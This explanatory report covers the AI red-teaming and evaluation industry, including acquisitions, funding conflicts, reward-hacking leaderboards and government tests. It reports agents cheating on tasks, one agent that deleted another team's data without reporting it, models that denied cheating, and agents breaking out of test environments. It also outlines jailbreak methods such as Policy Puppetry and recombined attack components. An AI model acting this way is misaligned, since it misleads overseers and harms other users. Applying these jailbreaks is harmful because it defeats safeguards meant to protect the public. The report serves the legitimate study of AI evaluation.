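Check Point gave Lakera a larger role than small acquisitions typically get. According to Calcalist, it planned to make Lakera's Zurich office its worldwide research and development centre for AI security, alongside its existing centre in Tel Aviv. Check Point (2025) has renamed Lakera's products Check Point AI Red Teaming and Check Point AI Agent Security. SecurityWeek reports that the company has since bought two more firms, Cyata and Cyclops, and the team from a third, Rotate, for an estimated $150 million in total, which is less than it paid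 for Lakera.

Gandalf, Lakera's password game, also survived. Check Point advertises it as the source of more than 80 million attack patterns. The company has a good reason to keep the game free, because charging would probably drive away most of the players, who invent new attacks without pay. But it could keep the game open to everyone and still stop sharing the attack data with outsiders.

CrowdStrike plans to put Dreadnode's technology into Falcon Guardian, which finds the AI agents in a company's systems and checks them against security standards. Deutscher reports that the product will use the weaknesses Dreadnode finds to recommend improvements. Dreadnode also tests MCP servers, the programs that connect agents to outside tools and data. At the same time, CrowdStrike announced a "kill switch" that lets a person stop an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting.

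That would be a considerable change for Dreadnode, whose earlier tools were for people who wanted to attack models themselves. A CrowdStrike customer may only want a ranked list of problems and instructions for fixing them. Independent researchers have more use for Dreadnode's editable attack scripts, so it matters to them whether CrowdStrike keeps supporting the open-source toolkit behind them.

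None of these four vendors depends on a frontier model for its revenue, so they have no obvious reason to hide a model's weaknesses. An alarming test result may even help them sell filters. But they can influence what gets tested through how they assign researchers' time. A researcher at an independent firm might spend three months on an unusual new kind of attack, while a vendor might prefer that the researcher use that time to fix false alarms for a large customer. The vendor may well be right about what the customer needs, but the attack would then go unstudied.

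### OpenAI and Promptfoo

People used Promptfoo's software to test models from both OpenAI and its competitors. Ian Webster, a former engineer at the chat service Discord, and Michael D'Angelo, a former head of engineering at Smile Identity, founded the company in 2024. By March 2026 it had 23 employees and had raised about $22 million from investors. More than 350,000 developers had used the software, with 130,000 active each month, and teams at over a quarter of the 500 largest American companies relied on it.

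A developer using Promptfoo supplies test prompts, a list of models and criteria for scoring the answers. Promptfoo can also generate attacks. A museum choosing between an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model for its visitor chatbot, for example, could run the same 200 attacks against both and count the failures. Since its sale, Promptfoo has belonged to the company that supplies one of those two models.

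OpenAI could bias such a comparison without meaning to. Suppose each model fails on 10 per cent of new attacks and on none that it has trained against. If OpenAI's model has trained against 150 of the 200 attacks, it will fail on 5 of the remaining 50. If Anthropic's model has trained against none of them, it will fail on 20. The museum would conclude that OpenAI's model was four times as secure, though both resist unfamiliar attacks equally well. Other labs can also train against attacks in a public tool, but OpenAI would see new ones first. There is no evidence that this has happened.

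OpenAI (2026) said it would build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses to create and run AI agents, and would continue to develop the open-source project. Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep supporting a wide range of models and providers. CRN reports that D'Angelo added on LinkedIn that the project would still accept outside contributions.

On 16 March 2026, Promptfoo announced that it had joined OpenAI and that its software remained open source under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute it. Cankurt's *Promptfoo*, an independent guide updated on 6 November 2026, still describes the core as free under that licence. It lists Anthropic and Google among the supported providers, along with Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer. A recent release added another outside provider. So far, the developers have continued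 to make the tool work with other companies' models, though only eight months have passed since the announcement.

Sacra, an investment research firm, reports that the free version includes every evaluation feature and every provider but limits the number of red-teaming probes, or individual attack attempts. A small company may never reach the limit, but a research group that wants to make several hundred thousand attempts on OpenAI's newest model might have to pay OpenAI or write its own attack software.

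If OpenAI changes its mind, the licence prevents it from taking back the versions it has already released, and anyone may continue the project from the last free copy. But attack tools go out of date quickly, so volunteers would have to keep adding new attacks and new models without the 23 people who knew the software best.

In June, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its own service for testing AI applications, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement (OpenAI, 2026). Evals became read-only for existing users after 31 October, and OpenAI scheduled the shutdown for 30 November. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) warns that a company that fails to move its tests in time may not notice, because its release software could still report success when a test never ran.

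The change probably makes most of these users more independent of OpenAI. They used to run their tests on OpenAI's servers and can now run them on their own computers, against any company's model. According to Sacra, Promptfoo's core tests don't require a company to send its prompts anywhere except to the model being tested. A bank that finds a fault in a rival lab's model therefore doesn't have to tell OpenAI. Companies that build and test their agents on Frontier are less independent, since OpenAI runs the platform and owns the test.

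OpenAI has considered buying other companies that examine AI systems or software. The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reports early talks with Trail of Bits, a security firm that finds and fixes flaws in open-source software. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that OpenAI also explored paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, whose technology is meant to reveal why AI models behave as they do. Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times in summer 2026, while staff were trying to understand why OpenAI's models had caused security breaches.

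On 16 November, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of the four organisations in its first programme of embedded assessments. A possible sale on that scale gives Goodfire a much larger financial interest than an ordinary testing fee would. If a harsh assessment lowered a $5 billion offer by 1 per cent, it would cost Goodfire's owners $50 million. Goodfire also has money from Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, so its financial interests are mixed. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Goodfire's findings may be sound, but readers who judge them should know about the talks.

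### Gray Swan, HiddenLayer and Haize Labs

Some of the best-known firms remain independent. Gray Swan raised $40 million in May 2026, and HiddenLayer raised $100 million that September, more than the reported price of Dreadnode.

Funding on this scale can let a firm operate for several years without having to sell itself. A company with 100 employees who each cost $250,000 a year would spend $40 million in about 19 months if it had no income. If customers paid it $15 million a year, the money would last four years. During that time the company could turn down a buyer, and perhaps also a lab that wanted too much control over its reports. But the new investors will want their money back with a profit, so a large round may only postpone a sale.

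Gray Swan's work for several competing labs probably makes it less attractive as an acquisition to any one of them. If OpenAI bought it, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would almost certainly stop sending it unreleased models, because it would belong to a competitor, and OpenAI would lose much of what it had paid for. A security vendor is a likelier buyer because it could keep all of the labs as customers. Promptfoo had less of this problem because developers can run its software without giving OpenAI access to anything.

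HiddenLayer plans to expand its runtime products, which puts it in direct competition with Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Check Point. It will have to persuade customers that a specialist's filter is enough of an improvement to justify adding another supplier.

Haize Labs remains independent but has switched to building AI agents for companies. Leonard Tang's work on automated judges had been leading in that direction, since a good judge is as useful for building an agent as for attacking one. For example, a team making a telephone agent for a plumbing company could run 1,000 simulated calls, have the judge pick out the 60 worst, and fix what went wrong in them.

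The change makes commercial sense, since a business will usually pay more for an agent that answers its phones than for a report on how such an agent might fail. But Haize Labs now has its own products to defend. It can find and fix their faults privately, and it has less reason to embarrass the developer of a model its agents depend on. Its skill in attacking models has become less available to everyone else, even without an acquisition.

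### Investors who are also customers or partners

Cisco was already an investor in Robust Intelligence when it decided to buy the company. Investors often learn more about a company's finances and products than outsiders can, which may have given Cisco an advantage over other bidders. Cisco's stake might also have discouraged its competitors from relying on Robust Intelligence.

Some investors also do business with the firms they back, including Snowflake, which sells data storage and AI tools to companies, and M12, Microsoft's venture fund. M12 co-led HiddenLayer's $50 million round in 2023, and Microsoft has used HiddenLayer's scanner to check models it offers to cloud customers.

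There are good reasons for such arrangements, since a customer that uses a product every day knows more about its quality than most investors do, and a young company benefits from both the money and the business. A minority investor can't normally order a firm to suppress a finding. But HiddenLayer would still have reason to be careful if it found a serious flaw in a Microsoft product, because it could upset an important partner that is also a part-owner.

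An investment from a customer can also make demand look stronger than it is. If a large company invests $5 million in a start-up and then buys $1 million of its software each year, the start-up can report growing sales, but the buyer has a financial interest in that growth. A sale to a company with no shares in the start-up is better evidence that the product works.

An investor's own business affects how much it gains from honest tests of AI models. Citi Ventures, which invested in Lakera before the sale, belongs to a bank, which benefits from honest tests of almost any model. Microsoft sells access to models and could lose customers if a test of one of them produced damaging results.

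## Attack research without a lab's contract

Several of these firms also attack models whose developers did not hire them and publish the results, partly for publicity. The results may still be sound, but a firm that picks its own targets can choose not to test a customer's model, so its choice of targets can be as informative as the scores it reports.

### Uninvited tests by Cisco and HiddenLayer

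In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reasons before it answers. Within two weeks the Robust Intelligence team, by then part of Cisco, and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania had tested it. They drew 50 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a public collection, and ran an automated attack with each. Cisco reported that all 50 attacks succeeded, compared with 26 per cent against OpenAI's o1-preview, and that the test cost less than $50.

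Fifty requests were enough to show that R1 was very weak. If a model resisted even 6 per cent of attacks, the chance of its failing 50 in a row would be

$$0.94^{50} \approx 4.5\%.$$

The sample was too small for finer comparisons. O1-preview failed 13 times in 50, which is consistent with a true failure rate of between about 16 and 40 per cent.

Cisco risked little by publishing its R1 results. DeepSeek was an unlikely customer, R1 was widely in the news, and Cisco had announced AI Defense two weeks earlier. A second test, in November 2025, is better evidence that the team could still embarrass large companies. It covered eight open-weight models, including some from Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Attacks spread over several messages had success rates ranging from 26 per cent against a small Google model to 93 per cent against Mistral Large 2, and worked two to ten times as often as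 single prompts. But the developers could not have stopped Cisco from testing these models, because they were open-weight.

HiddenLayer also attacked closed models. In April 2025 it described a jailbreak called Policy Puppetry, which disguises a request as a policy file and combines it with role play. HiddenLayer reported that the method worked, sometimes after small changes, on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and others. Microsoft's venture fund owns part of HiddenLayer, so the inclusion of Microsoft's models is a small sign that an investor's interests didn't decide what the firm published. The announcement is less useful for comparing the models, because HiddenLayer listed which ones the method worked on but gave no success rates over many attempts. Readers can't tell a model that the jailbreak beats once in 50 tries from one that it beats 49 times.

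### Counting publications before and after a sale

It is hard to tell whether new owners silence researchers by counting each firm's publications before and after its sale. The Robust Intelligence team's best-known attack paper, *Tree of Attacks*, appeared in 2023, the year before Cisco bought the firm, and its two best-known tests under Cisco appeared in 2025. Lakera released *Gandalf the Red* in early 2025 and the b3 benchmark that October, a month after Check Point announced its purchase. Protect AI is known less for papers than for free software and huntr, a programme that paid outside researchers to report flaws in open-source AI tools.

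Robust Intelligence has one prominent work from before its sale and two from after it, and Lakera has one from each period. These are only the best-known works, and they are too few to show a trend.

A complete count would depend heavily on what qualified as a publication. Protect AI would probably come far ahead of the other two if every disclosed flaw counted, because of the flaws outsiders found through huntr, but it might well come last if only research papers counted. Lakera must have done most of the work on b3 before the sale, yet a count by date would place b3 after Check Point's announcement. Cisco also employs researchers who never worked at Robust Intelligence, and including their papers could hide a fall in the original team's output.

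Even an accurate count of a firm's publications would leave out any report it withheld, such as one that would upset its owner. Listing the models each firm tested and checking which belong to its owners, investors or customers would be more informative. For Promptfoo, that would mean looking for an unflattering test of an OpenAI model.

### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan opened its Frontier Hazard Tracker to the public on 1 December 2026, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Besides jailbreaks and prompt injection, the benchmarks cover behaviour such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily) and dark patterns (manipulative design tricks). Gray Swan says its researchers write the benchmarks, run each new release on them and publish every result. Anyone may reuse the charts and their data.

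The promise to publish every result is valuable because it means a developer can't pay to hide a bad one. But Gray Swan decides which tests to run on each model. GPT-6.2 Astra's report contains 16 results, while Gemini 4 Neon's contains eight. The chemical misuse benchmark covers 54 models, while the one for reward hacking (cheating on a task to get a good score) covers 20. A model could look better than it is because Gray Swan hasn't yet run a test it would fail.

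Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. This makes the scores more trustworthy in that respect, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair. Gray Swan could address this by letting a government institute rerun some of the tests in confidence.

An update to the tracker on 2 December added results for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so Gray Swan is apparently ranking its own system alongside other people's, though the label lets readers see this. The same update credited Meta on the reward-hacking benchmark, which suggests that Meta had some part in the benchmark even though it develops models of the kind being tested.

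### Cheating agents and paying customers

The reward-hacking results are a good test of Gray Swan's independence because models from two of its customers, OpenAI and Anthropic, ranked highest. Gray Swan had named both companies as customers by October 2024. Google DeepMind has also sponsored Gray Swan's contests, and a Google model ranked last.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gray Swan tested each agent on 25 scenarios in 11 software environments and repeated each variant of a scenario five times. An agent cheated if it tampered with the scoring, reached the goal in a way that defeated the goal's purpose, or crossed a boundary it should have respected. For example, one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

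The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen come from the tracker's front page, and the others come from Faisal's article. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives the same figures for the top and bottom of the ranking.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
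|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | Nvidia, Moonshot and others | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

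OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places. Gemini 3.8 Flash's score was 78 times Astra's. This is the most dramatic comparison but also the least fair, because Flash belongs to an earlier generation of Google's models. Google's best score was ten times Astra's.

Small differences in the ranking mean little. Each score is the average of 25 scenarios, so an agent that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4 per cent, almost the same as Opus 5.5. Faisal reports an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 7.8 per cent for Opus 5.5, which nearly reaches Gemini 4 Neon's score.

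The results make one crude kind of bias unlikely, in which any company that gives Gray Swan money or help gets a good score. Google sponsored contests but came last. Nvidia is working with Gray Swan on 12 further benchmarks, yet InternetUA reports that Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the worst result for indirect prompt injection, with a 94.3 per cent chance of being broken within 15 different attacks. The best models in that test were Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, at 2.3 and 2.5 per cent, and Anthropic's models were close behind. Anthropic's Opus 5 also cheated more often than Gemini 4 Neon.

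Gray Swan could still favour its biggest customers over its smaller ones. It doesn't publish what each lab pays, so outsiders can't check whether scores rise with fees. But the ranking isn't evidence of favouritism, because an unbiased test would produce the same ranking if the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models do cheat less.

Gray Swan's customers might also do better on its public tests even if it scores every model fairly. The company sells labs pre-release tests that compare a model with rivals' models and with other versions of itself. A lab that buys these private tests may be practising for Gray Swan's way of judging models.

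Government tests offer a partial check. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. The models cheated in 7.8 to 14.1 per cent of runs, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. These rates are far above Astra's 0.8 per cent, but the institute used older models and different tasks. It also tested no Google model, so its results can't confirm how the developers rank.

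Researchers at the American government's CAISI read the records of agents attempting Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and looked for answers that the agents had found online. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, reports three cases for OpenAI's GPT-5 and one for o3. The researchers found none for any other model, including those from Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI looked worst in that earlier and much narrower test. Its models may have improved since, or the two tests may measure different behaviors.

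### Gray Swan's independence policy

Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with the tracker. According to InternetUA, the company says it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps editorial control over the results. Faisal adds that Gray Swan has a written conflict-of-interest policy but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The tracker does fairly well on the four questions about independence. Gray Swan chooses the models, needs no lab's approval to publish and pays for the tests. The weak point is that the company might have to abandon the tests if its largest lab customers left, even though no lab pays for them directly. The investment Gray Swan raised in May 2026 reduces this risk for a while.

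In its *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, promises to publish the share of its revenue that comes from AI developers and their employees. In 2025 OpenAI employees supplied 6 per cent and Anthropic employees 32 per cent, all as unconditional donations, and the developers themselves supplied nothing. Transluce also promises to disclose any evaluation that a developer paid for, and says it has done no such evaluations so far. Gray Swan could publish the same kind of percentage without revealing any customer's fee.

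Disclosing funding is useful but not enough. Readers can see from the Transluce figures that more than a third of the money came from people who work at two of the labs Transluce might evaluate, but they have to judge for themselves whether that affects its findings.

Zico Kolter, a founder of the testing company and chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, presented the tracker to the press. InternetUA's article quotes him saying that open-weight models need to behave well by default and that he hopes the tracker will make developers compete on safety. The article reports that an OpenAI model came first but doesn't mention Kolter's role at OpenAI.

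### What FAR.AI found

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, estimated how much it would cost an attacker to break four leading models. Its researchers took known jailbreaks apart, wrote software to recombine the pieces into new attacks, and sent the models several hundred thousand prompts. They counted an attack as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemical weapons or cybercrime.

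Grok 4.5 was the easiest to jailbreak. An attacker could expect to spend $58 to find a jailbreak that worked in every field, or $24 to find one for cyberattacks alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimated that finding one with its software would cost more than $14,000.

A price is easier to interpret than a success rate because it takes the number of attempts into account. If each candidate attack costs $c$ to try and a share $p$ of candidates are universal jailbreaks, an attacker can expect to spend $c/p$ to find one. At $1 per candidate, with one in 50 working, that is $50. If 3,000 candidates all fail, $p$ is unknown but probably below one in 1,000, since at that rate there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of 3,000 straight failures. The expected cost is then probably above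 $1,000. FAR.AI's $14,000 is likewise a minimum, and applies only to attackers who use its methods.

A skilled attacker might spend much less. FAR.AI says expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models, and that it left some of its attacks out of the test. It found some of the components in public forums and code collections, and says anyone could find them there in about 15 minutes.

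Like Gray Swan, FAR.AI placed an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model ahead of models from Google and xAI, although it used its own attacks and has different sources of funding. On the Gray Swan tracker, a single attempt at chemical misuse has a 1.4 per cent chance of breaking GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. FAR.AI's results don't confirm the reward-hacking scores, because resisting jailbreaks is different from not cheating and the two organisations tested different models. But the results do make it less likely that Gray Swan's business interests explain why OpenAI and Anthropic do so well across its tracker.

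FAR.AI isn't entirely free of the labs' money either. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five main supporters, including Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund. The AI Safety Fund is supported by the Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body. Google belongs to the Forum, but its model still did badly in the test. Because FAR.AI has several supporters, it could also lose one more easily than a company could lose its largest customer.

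Bak-Coleman doubts that the nonprofit evaluators are independent. He says many of them grew with money from effective altruism, a movement whose donors have paid for much of the work on AI risk. He notes that METR's former chief operating officer, now on its board, was also a founding adviser at Transluce, and that the chief executive of another evaluator, Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. He also objects that the AEF-1 standard lets an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Transluce's percentages wouldn't reveal such a stake if the donor had never worked for a developer. A donor who owned a lot of a lab's stock could then lose money because of an evaluation the donor had funded.

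### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR takes no money from frontier labs, but some of its work depends on what they agree to show it. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, Anthropic's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

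A contractor would have found it hard to write that about an important customer. But METR also drew on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of its report, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders can read that conclusion but can't check the examples. Anyone can reproduce an uninvited tester's evidence, but the tester can't see the company's monitoring.

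Even invited investigators can have narrow access. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI's staff had noticed agents breaking out of test environments as early as May, so the investigation can't settle whether the company should have acted two months earlier.

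### Government testers

In spring 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, tested Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini without telling their developers. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that two of the chatbots gave information about building and setting off a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and the other two helped plan attacks on the electrical grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. The investigators used research, surveillance and interviews with experts to check that the plans were workable.

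Every platform's safeguards reacted, for instance by refusing, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got round them with common techniques.

GAO answers the four questions about independence better than any company can. The senior opposition member of a congressional committee requested the work, taxpayers paid for it, and no developer had a say in publication. ABC News reported the results in November 2026 in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards*.

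The test was less informative about how the models compare. The results table lists the products as Platforms A to D, so a buyer can't tell which one produced which plan. GAO also didn't give a success rate, and without one, a platform that fails once after hours of effort could be either fairly strong or very weak. Gray Swan and FAR.AI, by contrast, name the models they test and report the number of failures.

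Government testers that work with the labs can run tests that an outsider with an ordinary account can't. In the UK institute's summer 2026 test, in which models attacked real people and organisations, the researchers had turned off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber requests, according to Axios. But the institute needs the labs' cooperation to keep this access, while GAO needed only accounts.

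### Universities and open-source tools

University researchers have tested both labs' models and security companies' products without needing a lab's contract. *Claudini* automated attacks on open-weight models, and two researchers in Edinburgh published how often Lakera's filter missed attacks. However, much of academics' most detailed work involves open-weight models because they usually have only ordinary accounts for closed ones.

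Free tools make some of this work cheaper. Nvidia's garak sends a model a large collection of known attacks and uses programs called detectors to evaluate the replies. Anyone can download it, run it on a model and publish the results. Nvidia couldn't stop people from using garak to test its own Nemotron models, because the licence allows others to copy and change the code. Like other collections of known attacks, garak is more useful for checking weaker models than for finding new faults in a frontier model.

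| Tester | Who chooses the target | Access | Who controls publication | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's tracker | Gray Swan | Released models | Gray Swan | Gray Swan, which also earns fees from labs |
| FAR.AI's leaderboard | FAR.AI | Released models | FAR.AI | Several funders, one of them supported by the labs' industry body |
| METR's risk review | METR, with Anthropic's cooperation | Includes material withheld from the public | METR, though some examples stay secret | Donors, but no frontier labs |
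| GAO's covert test | A member of Congress and GAO | Public chatbots | GAO | Taxpayers |
| University researchers | The researchers | Open-weight models and ordinary accounts | The researchers | Grants and universities |
| Users of garak | The user | Any model the user can reach | The user | The user, with a free tool from Nvidia |

### What can stop an uninvited tester

GAO's investigators continued despite account suspensions, but they had the backing of a government agency. A doctoral student who loses an account halfway through 5,000 prompts may have to throw away the results, because the developer may have updated the model by the time the student regains access.

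AI companies' terms of use commonly forbid customers from getting around safeguards, which is what a jailbreak does. A lab can give its contractors permission, so a company such as Gray Swan probably runs less risk of a ban than someone without a contract who sends the same prompts, though the lab can withdraw that permission.

The threat of a ban can distort research even if no ban follows. Suppose a researcher wants to compare two models, and one developer closes accounts quickly while the other rarely does. The researcher may send thousands of attacks to the second model and a few dozen to the first. The second model will then have many more published failures, partly because its developer was more tolerant.

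Open-weight models avoid this problem, but the strongest models are closed. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that some invited testers now get only days with a new model before its release, down from weeks, and that good tests of hacking skills are becoming too expensive because they use so much computing power. Uninvited testers have to wait for the release and pay list prices.

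### Computer crime law and protection for researchers

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law on hacking, makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation or to exceed the access one has. A researcher who jailbreaks a chatbot has permission to use it, but not in that way. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people don't exceed their access merely by misusing information they are entitled to reach. The ruling makes it less likely that breaching a chatbot's terms is in itself a crime, though the case concerned a police officer's search of a licence-plate database. A company could still sue for breach of contract.

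In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring charges under this law for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who look for security flaws in a way designed to avoid harm. Stealing data through a prompt injection clearly exposes a security flaw, but it is less clear that getting a chatbot to give racist advice or explain a poison does. The policy also doesn't bind the companies, and a later administration could withdraw it.

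Copyright law also restricts breaking the digital locks on software. Researchers asked for an exemption that would cover testing of generative AI, but the US Copyright Office recommended against it in October 2024. It reasoned that an exemption wouldn't remove many of the difficulties they described, because these came from the companies' control of their own services, through measures such as account suspensions.

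Shayne Longpre and colleagues had proposed a more direct solution that March, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. They asked labs to promise not to sue good-faith researchers and not to close their accounts for doing research. The second promise is harder to keep, because a criminal can claim to be a researcher. They suggested that labs let trusted outside bodies, such as universities, vouch for researchers, or give those whose accounts were closed a fair way to appeal.

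In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to report software flaws, published a standard promise that companies can make to people who test their AI systems. A company that adopts it treats good-faith research on those systems as authorised and agrees not to take legal action over that research. Adoption is voluntary, so the developers with the most to hide can decline.
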